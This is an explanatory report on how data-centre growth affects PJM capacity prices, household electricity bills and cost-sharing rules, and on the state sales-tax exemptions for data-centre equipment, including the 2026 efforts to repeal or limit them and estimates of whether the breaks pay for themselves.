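PJM holds a capacity auction to ensure that enough power plants will be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak for a future year, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers until it has bought enough. All winning plants receive the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day.

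For the year that began in June 2024, power plants were paid $28.92 per megawatt per day for being available. In the next auction, the price rose to $269.92. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant would earn about $99 million a year, up from about $11 million.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has calculated how much data centres added to the cost of each auction by working out what the auction would have cost without their demand.

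| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total value | Due to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The prices and totals come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The trade publication RTO Insider reported the monitor's figure for 2025. Utility Dive, another trade publication, reported the monitor's figures for 2028 and for all four high-priced auctions combined, a total of $29.4 billion. The 2026 figure is that total minus the figures for the other three years. The data centres' share has fallen partly because a price cap now limits how much they can add to the price. Without the cap,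 the price would have been higher in each of the last three auctions.

About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027 relates to data centres that were not yet built but could open by then, according to Utility Dive. PJM (2025) announced that it had raised its peak demand forecast for that auction by about 5,250 megawatts, of which data centres accounted for nearly 5,100. Inflated connection requests therefore cost money long before anyone knows which requests were real.

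The jump had other causes besides data centres. In the auction for 2025, PJM changed how it rates plants' reliability and bought about 12,000 megawatts less capacity than the year before, even though Dominion Energy's Virginia territory had joined the auction. In its report on the shortfall in the auction for 2027, PJM blames both the surge in data-centre demand and global supply-chain problems.

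High prices have so far brought few of the new plants they are meant to encourage. The auction for 2028 brought in only 525 megawatts of new supply and left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target, with a reserve of 14.7 per cent instead of 20 per cent. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), by staff of New Jersey's utility regulator, attributes this to developers' uncertainty about how many data centres will be built and what rules future auctions will follow. It also points to prices guaranteed for only a single year, a poor basis for building a plant that lasts decades. PJM accepts that the price cap can also reduce investment, so protecting customers now may prolong the shortage.

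The effect on bills varies by state. New Jersey's utilities buy power through PJM's markets, and average bills there rose by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, which Lahvis and colleagues attribute partly to capacity prices. Customers have some protection in states where utilities own their plants, according to a Berkeley Lab presentation published by IPPSR, a policy institute at Michigan State University. Customers will pay less than the full $16.4 billion at auction prices, because some utilities supply themselves or hold long-term contracts.

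The average wholesale energy price in PJM also rose by 50.4 per cent in 2025, from $33.74 to $50.73 per megawatt-hour, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Higher natural gas prices caused part of the increase, so data centres cannot account for all of it.

### What households may pay later

*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's legislative audit commission, JLARC, estimates that a typical household served by Dominion could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, after allowing for inflation, for the power plants and transmission lines that data centres require. Consultants working for the commission forecast that, without limits on building, the state's demand for power would double within ten years, mainly because of data centres.

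JLARC also found that data centres already pay the full cost of serving them, which supporters of the industry often quote. Both findings can be true. In the invented system above, new plants and wires costing $1.5 billion a year raise the average price to 10.9 cents. If data centres and existing customers all pay that average, existing customers' rates rise by 0.9 cents. The data centres add $2 billion a year to the system's costs but pay $1.1 billion, and existing customers cover the remaining $0.9 billion.

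In Texas, data centres may raise household bills more through wholesale prices than through charges for new transmission lines. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 announced projects with a total demand of 38.9 GW by 2030. In the model, with weather like that of 2023, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour between May and October, or about $15 a month for a home with average American use. Higher wholesale prices made up 68 per cent of the increase and transmission charges 32 per cent. With the weather of other recent years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

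Location mattered as much as size. The team added 5 GW of data centres at each of six places in turn, without building anything else. With the data centres at Houston, the grid fell 34.5 GWh short of demand over the season, while at Childress, in the north-west, the shortfall was 18.7 TWh, more than 500 times as much. Letting companies build gas plants beside the data centres cut the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents.

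The wholesale part of the increase grows unevenly, from 0.67 cents when companies build a quarter of the announced projects to 0.76 cents at three-quarters and 1.12 cents when they build them all. The total is therefore sensitive to how many projects fail, and many will. The model also has data centres drawing 33 to 38 GW almost constantly, whereas Berkeley Lab puts average use at about half of a site's connection capacity. For both reasons, the 1.64 cents is better read as the increase from a full build-out than as a forecast.

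Goldman Sachs expected AI infrastructure to raise US electricity costs by 6 per cent between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3 per cent by 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

### Who decides how to split the cost

Federal and state regulators each control part of a bill. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, including PJM's auctions. State commissions set the retail rates that utilities charge. A state commission can therefore decide how much of a utility's costs fall on households, but it cannot change PJM's auction price.

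When a utility asks for new rates, its regulator first decides how much money the utility may collect in total. The regulator then divides that sum among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories, according to each class's energy use, demand at peak times and number of customers. Finally, it sets the charges for each class. If the regulator assigns households a larger share, their bills can rise even if the utility's total costs stay the same.

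The way regulators divide the cost of transmission lines affects other customers' bills. If data centres draw 30 GW of a 100 GW peak and a regulator divides the cost by demand at the peak, they pay 30 per cent. If they predict the peak and cut their draw to 10 GW for those few hours, they pay only 12.5 per cent, and everyone else pays the rest for the same lines. In the Texas model, the increase for households was 1.87 cents when data centres were left out of the cost sharing altogether, compared with 1.64 cents when they were included.

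JLARC suggested that Virginia put data centres in a separate customer class, change the rules for sharing costs, and update rates more often. A separate class lets the regulator see what it costs to serve data centres and charge them for it. Frequent updates matter because, when the system is growing fast, rates set three years ago reflect data centres that were much smaller.

### Large-load tariffs and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

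A large-load tariff is a special contract for very big customers. It addresses the risk that a utility builds for a data centre that then closes or uses less power than it requested. The customer usually must commit for a long period, pay a minimum bill whatever it uses, and pay a fee if it leaves early. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware are among the states that have pursued such commitments, according to Watten and colleagues.

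Suppose a data centre asks for 500 megawatts, and the lines and substation built for it cost the utility $30 million a year for 15 years. A charge of $5 a month per kilowatt would recover that if the site used all 500 megawatts. If it uses 200, the utility collects $12 million and other customers cover $18 million. With a minimum bill based on 80 per cent of the requested power, the utility collects $24 million and other customers cover $6 million. If the company closes the site after six years, the utility still has $270 million to recover. An exit fee equal to the remaining minimum bills would recover $216 million of that.

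Other customers are fully protected only if the minimum is 100 per cent and the company can pay. Small utilities are most at risk. JLARC warns that a customer-owned electric cooperative could go bankrupt if a data centre failed to pay a large enough power bill.

A tariff of this kind does little about wholesale prices, which accounted for two-thirds of the increase in the Texas model.

The commitments in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 go further, because its seven signatories promised to supply or buy new generation as well as pay for grid upgrades. But the pledge offers customers no refund if the new plants start up later than the data centres and wholesale prices rise in the meantime. It also covers only the companies that signed, which do not include colocation firms such as Equinix and Digital Realty.

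Since the pledge is voluntary, customers still depend on utility contracts and state rules for protection. A 2026 New Jersey law requires the state to start making data centres bear more of the costs and risks of serving them.

Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, says that even a company that wants to keep the pledge cannot do so under PJM's current rules. PJM buys capacity for all its customers in one auction at one price, so extra demand from data centres raises the price for everyone. Bowring told Utility Dive that data centres should either contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Households would then no longer pay for capacity bought for data centres that may never open.

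In July 2026, PJM's board was preparing a narrower plan, a one-off auction to buy roughly the 6.8 GW it lacked. Any such change needs FERC's approval.

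## What states give up to attract data centres, and why some are stopping

Most states have chosen not to tax the equipment inside a data centre. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts 38 states that offer data centres some kind of tax break, according to Wisconsin Watch. For years these breaks cost little. Texas lost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, as Cobler and Mahajan (2026) report in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*. Georgia, Ohio, Texas and Virginia now each lose more than $1 billion a year, and some politicians in all four want to limit or end the exemptions.

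### What an exemption covers

Virginia's exemption covers servers, routers, the software that runs them, chillers and backup generators, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). It also covers later upgrades and replacements, which account for much of its long-run cost. It does not cover software sold separately or general building work. Both the operator and the tenants of a colocation building can claim it.

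To qualify for a tax break, an operator signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency and promises a minimum investment and number of jobs. The minimums are lower in distressed areas, and a company that falls short has to repay the state. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak, 2026) describes the terms in Virginia and Texas, and Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* describes those in Ohio.

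| State | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs or payroll | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $150 million | 50 jobs | Until June 2035 |
| Texas, standard | $200 million | 20 jobs | 10 years, or 15 for investments above $250 million |
| Texas, large projects | $500 million | 40 jobs | 20 years |
| Ohio | $100 million over three years | $1.5 million payroll a year | Set in each agreement |

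Texas sets conditions on floor space and wages for its sales tax exemption and excludes colocation buildings. The standard exemption covers only state sales tax, but large projects are also exempt from local sales tax.

In Ohio, companies negotiate privately with the state's development agency, JobsOhio. The terms become public when a five-member board, the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, votes on them. Some companies get a full sales tax exemption and others a partial one. In December 2025 the board gave Crusoe Energy Systems a 50% exemption for ten years on a planned $444 million data centre in Springfield. Amazon's agreement, signed in 2014, could last until 2055.

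A local property-tax abatement is a separate tax break, in which a county or city agrees to charge one company less property tax for a number of years. Companies pay sales tax once, when they buy something, and most of it goes to the state. They pay property tax every year on the value of the building, and in many places on the equipment too, and that money goes to local government. If a county with a 1 per cent property tax waives half the bill on a $3 billion building for ten years, it gives up $150 million, on top of any sales tax the state has waived.

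Supporters of the exemptions say local property tax makes up for the sales tax the state gives up. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the colocation firm Equinix, described this as a shift from one tax to the other in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). But the shift is only partial where local governments also give abatements. Several in Georgia have given Microsoft property-tax breaks worth tens of millions of dollars, although the company said in January 2026 that it would stop asking for them. Critics have also accused some assessors, including Fulton County's, of undervaluing data centres. Virginia's report on its exemption leaves out local incentives because the state does not collect figures on them, so residents can't see the combined cost of the two breaks.

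### Why AI makes the exemption more expensive

Suppose a company builds a $10 billion campus in a state with a 6 per cent sales tax, and $7 billion of that goes on equipment exempt from the tax. The state forgoes $420 million when the campus opens, and the same amount each time the company replaces all the equipment at the same price. If that happens every five years, the company buys four sets in 20 years and saves $1.68 billion in tax.

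The 70 per cent share in this example is realistic. Companies that used Virginia's exemption invested $48.6 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2025, and 68 per cent of it went on exempt equipment and software. They saved about 5.9 cents on each dollar of exempt spending.

A company that invested only Virginia's $150 million minimum, and spent the same share on equipment, would save $6.3 million. The law gives the $10 billion campus 67 times as much without requiring any more jobs. The cost therefore grew without legislators having to vote for an increase, because companies bought more equipment, particularly for AI. Exempt purchases in Virginia rose by 53 per cent between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, while the number of operators claiming the exemption rose from 48 to 56, so the average claimant bought nearly a third more.

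The invented campus replaces its equipment every five years. This is an industry rule of thumb that the Virginia Department of Taxation also uses, though the department notes that more companies are keeping equipment for longer. Walczak says a cutting-edge data centre is likely to move its servers to less demanding work within three years and buy new ones. If the invented campus replaced its equipment every three years, it would buy seven sets in 20 years, and the state would forgo $2.94 billion.

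Wisconsin's estimates show the same pattern in real projects. The state's Legislative Fiscal Bureau expects the state to lose $1.5 billion in sales tax while companies build and equip a group of large data centres, mainly in Mount Pleasant, Port Washington and Beaver Dam, and $369 million a year once they are running. At that rate, the tax lost on operations would match the tax lost on construction and equipment after about four years.

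### What each state loses, and what it expected to lose

States count the cost in different ways. Some include the local share of the sales tax, and some report by fiscal year, usually July to June, instead of calendar year. The table gives recent figures for six states, with an earlier official estimate where one exists.

| State | Period | Revenue forgone | Taxes counted | Earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
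| Virginia | Fiscal 2025 | $1.94 billion | State and local | About $100 million a year |
| Texas | Fiscal 2025 | More than $1 billion | State | $130 million |
| Georgia | Fiscal 2026 (forecast) | $2.5 billion | State and local | $327 million |
| Ohio | Calendar 2025 | Nearly $1.6 billion, plus $446 million | State, plus local | $136 million, state only |
| Pennsylvania | Fiscal 2026–27 (forecast) | $188 million | State | – |
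| Wisconsin | Construction period, then each year | $1.5 billion, then $369 million | State | None made |

The Virginia total comes from the operators' own reports, which the state did not check. Bloomberg Tax gives a lower figure of $1.6 billion for the same year, about 16 times the first projections. The lower figure is the fairer one to compare with those projections, because it probably leaves out at least part of the money that would have gone to local governments, which the operators' total includes.

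Cobler and Mahajan report a revenue loss of at least $1.3 billion for Texas in 2026, and the state comptroller expects the state to lose $3.2 billion over the next two years. Cobler and Mahajan consider even the comptroller's figure a vast underestimate because of the number of new sites.

The figures for Georgia conflict because they cover different things. Data-centre companies use two of the state's sales-tax exemptions, one for large data centres and another for bulk purchases of computer equipment. The $2.5 billion forecast from the Governor's Office of Planning and Budget covers both exemptions and counts state and local tax. A University of Georgia study of only the exemption for large data centres put its cost at more than $700 million a year from 2027. Bloomberg Tax gave $625 million in an article from before the governor's office published its new forecast in February 2026. All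 three figures may be right, but the $2.5 billion forecast is the best guide to what Georgia gives up, although other technology companies may use the bulk-purchase exemption too.

Ohio's tax department seems to have estimated the state's lost revenue by applying the 5.75 per cent sales tax to everything that data centres with exemptions invested. They reported $27.2 billion of capital investment in 2025, according to BG Independent News' *DeWine pauses tax exemptions for data new centers*, and 5.75 per cent of that is $1.56 billion, almost exactly the official figure. The same calculation comes close to the official figure for 2024. If the department did treat the whole investment as taxable, its estimate is too high, because sales tax does not normally apply to land or builders' wages. If only 68 per cent of the spending were taxable, as in Virginia, the state's loss would be about $1.1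 billion, still eight times what Ohio had forecast.

In Pennsylvania, City & State PA (2026) reports that the state expects the annual cost to reach $517 million by 2030.

### Why the forecasts were so far out

Ohio's tax department based its forecast of revenue lost to data-centre tax breaks on past claims, Fortune (2026) reports. In November 2024 it expected to lose $136 million in fiscal 2025 and $142 million in fiscal 2026. According to the Ohio Senate, the state later calculated that it had already lost $554.9 million in calendar 2024. The forecast was therefore wrong even about the year in which the department published it. The difference between fiscal and calendar years cannot explain a gap that large.

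Past tax-break claims are a poor guide to future losses when a few companies are about to spend far more than the whole industry spent before. The hypothetical campus would save $420 million at opening, three times what Ohio expected to lose to all its data centres in a year. Estimates for single deals can also be too low. In 2014 Ohio estimated that Amazon's exemption would cost $77 million. Zach Schiller of Policy Matters Ohio, a group that opposes the subsidies, told Bloomberg Tax that the cost could reach 20 times that, or about $1.5 billion, after Amazon's expansions.

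Georgia's forecast changed the fastest. In May 2025 the state expected to lose $327 million in tax revenue in fiscal 2026, and eight months later it raised that estimate to $2.5 billion. Wisconsin had no forecast when it passed its exemption in July 2023. The Legislative Fiscal Bureau gave only a hypothetical example because it did not know how much companies would build.

These forecasts were all too low, but the latest ones may not be. Forecasters now rely on announced projects instead of past claims, and many of those projects will open late or not at all. Georgia's forecast of $2.5 billion and Pennsylvania's of $517 million could be too high.

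Good Jobs First wants a cap on companies' tax savings, which would limit a state's losses if its forecast were wrong. Ohio does not limit the number of agreements its board may approve or the revenue it may waive. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that every such programme should have an expiry date. Georgia's exemption for large data centres ends in 2031, so companies can claim it for five more years.

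### States that publish no figure

Fourteen states do not disclose how much revenue they lose to data centre tax breaks, according to an April 2026 count by Good Jobs First, reported in States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). They are Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. The group had counted 12 a year earlier. It counts property-tax breaks as well as sales-tax exemptions, which is why Oklahoma appears even though it charges data centres full sales tax on equipment.

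States that keep their totals secret often cite taxpayer confidentiality, as Indiana did. Virginia protects companies' confidentiality but still publishes totals. Since 2022 every company that uses its exemption has had to report its jobs, wages, investment and exempt purchases each year, and the state publishes only the sums. It received 62 reports for fiscal 2025. However, some companies appear to have listed chillers as construction instead of exempt equipment, so the tax they saved looks too large for the equipment they reported. The method also works only where enough companies claim the exemption to hide each company's figures in the total.

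The lack of figures makes it hard for legislators to judge a proposal to end an exemption. In North Carolina, the governor asked lawmakers to phase out every tax exemption for large data centres by 2032. *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax breaks* (Skibell, 2026) reports only that the phase-out might restore "millions if not billions" of dollars to the budget.

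### The argument that states give nothing away

Jared Walczak made the most thorough defence of the exemptions in a July 2026 paper for the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes. He argues that sales tax should fall on what households consume and never on the equipment businesses use to produce it. On this view, a server is production equipment, like a metalworking machine, so a state that exempts it gives up no revenue it should have collected.

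Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 automatically exempt manufacturing machinery, and only Nevada makes manufacturers meet conditions to qualify. But only New York and West Virginia automatically exempt all data centres. Texas's exemption for manufacturing is worth $11.5 billion a year, several times what the state waives for data centres, yet it has not met comparable opposition.

Walczak attributes the difference to an accident of history. States wrote their exemptions for machines that make physical goods, which excluded servers. By the late 2000s Virginia was losing data-centre projects to North Carolina and other states. It responded with a sales-tax exemption for companies that promised investment and jobs, and other states copied it. Politicians could then point to projects their policy had attracted, which in Walczak's view made ordinary tax treatment look like a favour.

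One economic drawback of taxing business equipment is pyramiding, in which the same final product is taxed more than once. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 million of servers and rents out the computing to an online shop, which sells $200 million of furniture to households. A 6 per cent tax on the furniture raises $12 million. If the state also taxes the servers, it collects another $6 million. If the companies pass that on, the furniture costs $206 million and the tax on it rises to $12.36 million. Households then pay $18.36 million in tax, or 9.2 per cent of the original price, although the receipt shows only 6 per cent. Other countries avoid this by taxing only the value each business adds.

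The other drawback of taxing equipment is that it drives investment away. A tax on servers gives a company a reason to build in another state, while a tax on final sales does not, because customers pay it at the rate of the state where they live. In an earlier analysis for the Tax Foundation, a research group, Walczak modelled a $1 billion data centre with $220 million in annual revenue and $33 million in profit. It would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and an average of $9.7 million a year after that, which is 29 per cent of its annual profit. The burden depends heavily on the assumed profit, which is only 3.3 per cent of the investment. If the profit were $100 million a year, the tax after the first year would take less than 10 per cent of it.

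Critics reply that states have to collect the tax at some stage, and that many do not tax the finished product either. Business customers often pay no sales tax on cloud computing, and people pay nothing for a search engine or a social network. If a state exempts both the servers and the service, it may never collect any sales tax. Walczak answers that businesses that buy computing build its cost into the prices of products that shoppers pay tax on. He estimates that free services make up about 15 per cent of what data centres produce, though he acknowledges that nobody has a precise figure.

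That answer works better for the country as a whole than for the state that hosts the data centres. If a data centre in Virginia serves a shop in Ohio, Ohio collects the tax on the shop's sales, while Virginia gives up the tax on the servers. Supporters of Walczak's rule would call this correct, since they think each state should tax its own shoppers. But a state with far more data centres than its own residents need gives up much more than it can expect to recover through sales tax.

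Critics also reply that the exemption treats businesses unequally. Walczak accepts that every state still taxes some business purchases. A state that taxes a small firm's computers but exempts a hyperscaler's is favouring the hyperscaler, even if, in theory, neither purchase should be taxed. The minimum investment requirement makes this worse, because a company building a $50 million data centre in Virginia would normally pay tax that a company building a $10 billion one avoids. Walczak would remove the conditions so that every data centre qualified, while most critics would remove the exemption.

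The theory gives legislators a good reason not to single out servers for tax in a state that exempts factory machines. But if companies would still buy the equipment there when it is taxed, a state that exempts $33 billion of it collects less revenue than one that taxes it, and legislators have to raise other taxes or spend less. Virginia treats the waived tax as the cost of an incentive when it calculates the return on the exemption.

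### The reversals of 2026

In 2021 and 2022, 44 of the 45 data-centre bills introduced in state legislatures offered tax breaks or other incentives. In 2026 only 61 of 262 dealt with incentives, according to an analysis that Wisconsin Watch cites. Most of the rest would regulate energy use, the environment or disclosure.

Money is one reason for the change. Federal pandemic aid has ended, and states expect the 2025 federal tax law to strain their budgets further. Legislators in Georgia and Ohio wanted to use the revenue from data centres to help pay for income-tax cuts. The industry's growth has also weakened the argument that it needs help. Greg Vitali, the Democrat who sponsored Pennsylvania's repeal bill, called the exemption unnecessary because developers had already proposed so many data centres there.

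Virginia kept its tax exemption for data centres and added a tax on their electricity use. The legislature ended its 2026 regular session without a budget, largely because Senate Democrats wanted to abolish the exemption and House Democrats wanted to keep it. In June lawmakers settled on the electricity tax, the first statewide one in the country, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*.

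Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour will offset only a small part of the $1.94 billion that the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. A site with a one-gigawatt connection that used 4.4 TWh a year would pay about $48 million. To recover the full cost, the state would have to tax about 176 TWh, nearly as much electricity as all data centres in the United States used in 2024.

**North Carolina** lawmakers agreed on a smaller change. Under their $34 billion budget deal, which they were due to send to Governor Josh Stein on 2 July, data centres would lose a tax break on electricity worth about $20 million a year but keep at least two others. Stein had asked for an end to all of them by 2032, and the industry had warned that companies would then see the state as "closed for business".

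Pennsylvania came close to repealing its tax exemption for data centres in June. The House voted 197 to 5 to end it, and the Senate added the same language to a different tax bill that afternoon, according to States Newsroom (2026). The amended Senate version went to the House Rules Committee on 26 June, the last action listed in LegiScan's *PA HB1667*. The two chambers never passed the same bill. The budget that followed had no tax bill attached, so the exemption stayed in place (Altoona Mirror, 2026).

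Repeal was difficult partly because the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, wanted to replace the exemption with one open only to developers who protect customers from higher electricity prices, work with local communities, create well-paid jobs and meet environmental standards. The House passed a bill to do this, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, but it did not become law. Democrats blamed Senate Republicans, according to Spotlight PA (2026). In July, Shapiro would not tell reporters whether he would sign a full repeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In early November, repeal was still only a possibility and 16 sites held certificates for the exemption, according to *What to know about Pennsylvania's data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026).

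**Ohio** has stopped granting new exemptions, but the law still allows them. The legislature voted in 2025 to end the exemption for future data centres, but Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, vetoed that part of the budget. In late May 2026, after the state published new cost figures, DeWine asked the Tax Credit Authority to stop considering new requests while legislators studied the issue. The state's Chamber of Commerce and some labour unions warned that companies would go to other states. Companies that already had exemptions kept them.

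In June, legislators tried to pass a wider bill that would have halved new sales-tax breaks, limited local abatements to 50 per cent, regulated water use and created a separate electricity rate for data centres. The bill collapsed late on the last night before the summer recess after some House members objected to extending the sales-tax break, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Signal Ohio (2026) called the outcome a major win for technology companies.

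A narrower bill, Ohio General Assembly's *S. B. No. 374*, is still pending, sponsored by the Democrat Kent Smith and the Republican Louis Blessing. It would prohibit new exemptions, and the current version would take effect in October 2027. It had its first Senate hearing in late November, three weeks after Ohio voters approved every local measure against data centres on the ballot. Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass with only weeks left in the session. One senator, George Lang, told the sponsors that the state "doesn't need the money" and asked whether they would accept a trade that ended both the tax break and local moratoriums. If nothing passes, the next governor could resume granting exemptions.

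Texas has not changed its tax exemption for data centres so far. Its legislature next meets in January 2027. Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, called the new cost figures "unsustainable" and said she was considering a bill to repeal or review the exemption.

Arizona has paused new exemptions, and Minnesota has restricted its exemptions. In 2026, Georgia's legislature considered several bills to end the state's exemption before 2031, but the exemption was still in force in June.

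Even a full repeal may save little at first, because states have promised many companies exemptions that last for decades. Brian Chavez, a Republican state senator in Ohio, said these commitments limit what the legislature can do. All the revenue Ohio lost to the exemption in 2025 went to companies with existing agreements, which Senate Bill 374 would not change. Walczak argues that breaking such promises would discourage companies in other industries from investing, because they might expect the same treatment. Companies in Virginia bought servers on the understanding that replacements would stay free of sales tax until at least 2035.

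Washington State's legislature has already ended the tax exemption on replacement servers for data centres, a change that Governor Bob Ferguson's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Ferguson has since proposed ending the remaining exemption, on equipment and installation for new data centres. That would raise a little over $25 million a year, according to Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Ferguson will include the proposal in the 2027–29 budget plan, and the legislature has not yet voted on it.

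## Jobs, taxes and whether the data centres would have come anyway

The true cost of a sales-tax exemption depends on the but-for share, the share of data-centre investment that would not have come without it.

### The break-even share

Of every dollar of sales tax a state waives, the but-for share, *b*, goes to companies that would have put their servers somewhere else without the exemption, so the state loses nothing on it. The state does lose the remaining 1 − *b*, which goes to companies that would have built there anyway.

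The projects that came because of the exemption also bring in other state taxes, such as income tax on builders' wages. Let *T* be the other state tax that data centres bring in for each dollar waived. Only *bT* of it results from the exemption, so

net gain per dollar waived = *bT* − (1 − *b*),

and the state breaks even when *b* = 1/(1 + *T*).

If *T* is 50 cents, the state breaks even when two-thirds of the investment came because of the exemption. A state that waives $1 billion a year would gain $350 million if 90 per cent of the investment came because of the exemption, and lose $625 million if only 25 per cent did.

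The formula covers only the state's budget. It leaves out county and city property tax, residents' take-home pay, the cost of public services for the site and for new residents, and any effect on electricity bills. It also treats *T* as fixed, although the state collects most of the other tax during construction.

### Where the 90 per cent came from

The most influential estimate of the but-for share, the proportion of investment that would not have come without the tax break, is the 90 per cent in JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019). JLARC's analysts at the University of Virginia could not observe what companies would have done without the exemption, so they based their estimate on the size of the tax saving. Data centres had saved about $400 million between fiscal 2010 and 2017, equal to 21 per cent of their estimated operating costs over 20 years. The analysts then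 applied a scale that converts the size of an incentive into a but-for share, which gave a figure of "up to 90 percent". JLARC warned that this method ignored every other factor in site choice.

The scale came from Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute who takes a much less favourable view of incentives in general. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed the American research and concluded that at least 75 per cent of firms that receive incentives would have made a similar decision without them. The typical but-for share is therefore 25 per cent or less, and Bartik thinks many studies overestimate it. JLARC's 90 per cent does not contradict this, since a larger incentive should sway more firms, but the estimate depends on Virginia's exemption being unusually large.

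The exemption looks large compared with operating costs but small compared with investment. JLARC's report puts its cost at 3.3 per cent of what companies invested. The revised work by Bahar and Wright, summarised by Brookings, puts state incentives at about 2 per cent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale sites. A saving of that size might decide between two similar sites, but it could hardly make up for a lack of power or fibre.

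Bahar and Wright put incentives at 62 per cent of investment in colocation counties. That is far above any sales-tax rate, so the figure may compare the tax that tenants save on their servers with what the landlord spends on the building. Even so, the exemption probably matters more to colocation firms, whose tenants can easily rent space in another state. Bahar and Wright point out that colocation sites have the smallest gains in jobs.

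In 2024, JLARC offered some further evidence that the exemption attracts data centres. All the country's primary data-centre markets except those in California and northern New Jersey were in states that exempted the equipment from sales tax or had no such tax. Those two markets were small given how close they were to Silicon Valley and New York, but high land and electricity costs could also explain that. Company representatives told JLARC that letting the exemption expire would hurt Virginia, but they had an interest in keeping it whether or not it had decided where they built.

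### Newer and lower estimates

Georgia's first evaluation, in 2022, used JLARC's estimate of 90 per cent because too few companies had used the state's exemption to supply any data. By 2025 the state had records on 34 data centres, which researchers at the University of Georgia combined with a national database. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimated that 30 per cent of the state's data-centre activity would not have happened without the exemption. In *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (2025), they found that the equivalent share in Minnesota fell from 50 per cent in 2013 to 24 per cent in 2024. They attribute the fall to neighbouring states adopting exemptions or loosening their conditions.

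Both estimates come from a fixed-effects regression, which follows each state over time so that unchanging features, such as climate, cannot affect the result. Justice and Shepherd also controlled for changes in electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers.

The method has weaknesses. The researchers estimated data-centre jobs from floor space because nobody publishes job counts for every site. If a state adopts an exemption just as companies are about to arrive anyway, the regression overstates the exemption's effect. So many states now offer exemptions that few without one remain for comparison.

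An average across states may also be a poor guide to the effect of one state repealing its exemption alone. Justice and Shepherd think that an exemption would rarely put a state on a company's shortlist, but that lacking one could take it off. If so, the but-for share (the share of data centres that depend on the exemption) could be higher than 30 per cent in a state that repealed alone.

An error by Georgia's auditors shows how much job estimates depend on the share of data centres attributed to the tax exemption. Their summary, published on 24 December 2025, credited the exemption with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 in operations, according to GPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster. The corrected version of the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) gives 8,505 and 1,641. The auditors did not explain the error, but the new figures are exactly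 30 per cent of the old ones, which indicates that the first version had credited the exemption with every data centre in Georgia.

### What states get back

Official evaluators usually compare the other tax a state collects with the total it waived. By that measure Virginia got back 72 cents on the dollar in the 2019 report and 48 cents in the 2024 one, and JLARC concluded that the exemption does not pay for itself. This comparison suits a grant, which the state pays out in cash, but it overstates the cost of an exemption, because the state could not have taxed servers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

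The last two columns of this table apply the break-even formula to the official figures.

| State and period | But-for share | Other state tax per $1 waived | Break-even share | Net result per $1 waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, fiscal 2010–17 | 90% | 72 cents | 56% | Gain of 62 cents |
| Virginia, 2024 report | 90%, if unchanged | 48 cents | 65% | Gain of 38 cents |
| Georgia, fiscal 2025 | 30% | 9 cents | 77% | Loss of 61 cents |
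| Minnesota, 2024 | 24% | 21 cents | 53% | Loss of 55 cents |

If the 90 per cent figure is right, Virginia's exemption makes money for the state, contrary to JLARC's conclusion. If Virginia's share is 30 per cent, as in Georgia, the 48 cents falls to 16 and the state loses 54 cents on each dollar. For Georgia, the formula reduces the fiscal 2025 loss from the official $433 million to about $290 million.

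Minnesota's 21 cents is probably too high. It represents $14.7 million of tax, but the evaluation estimates that the exemption added only $21.4 million to the state's economy that year. The state would have had to collect about two-thirds of the new output in tax, which no state does. The researchers may not have reduced the tax figure to the 24 per cent share. If they had, the state would have got back about 5 cents and lost 71.

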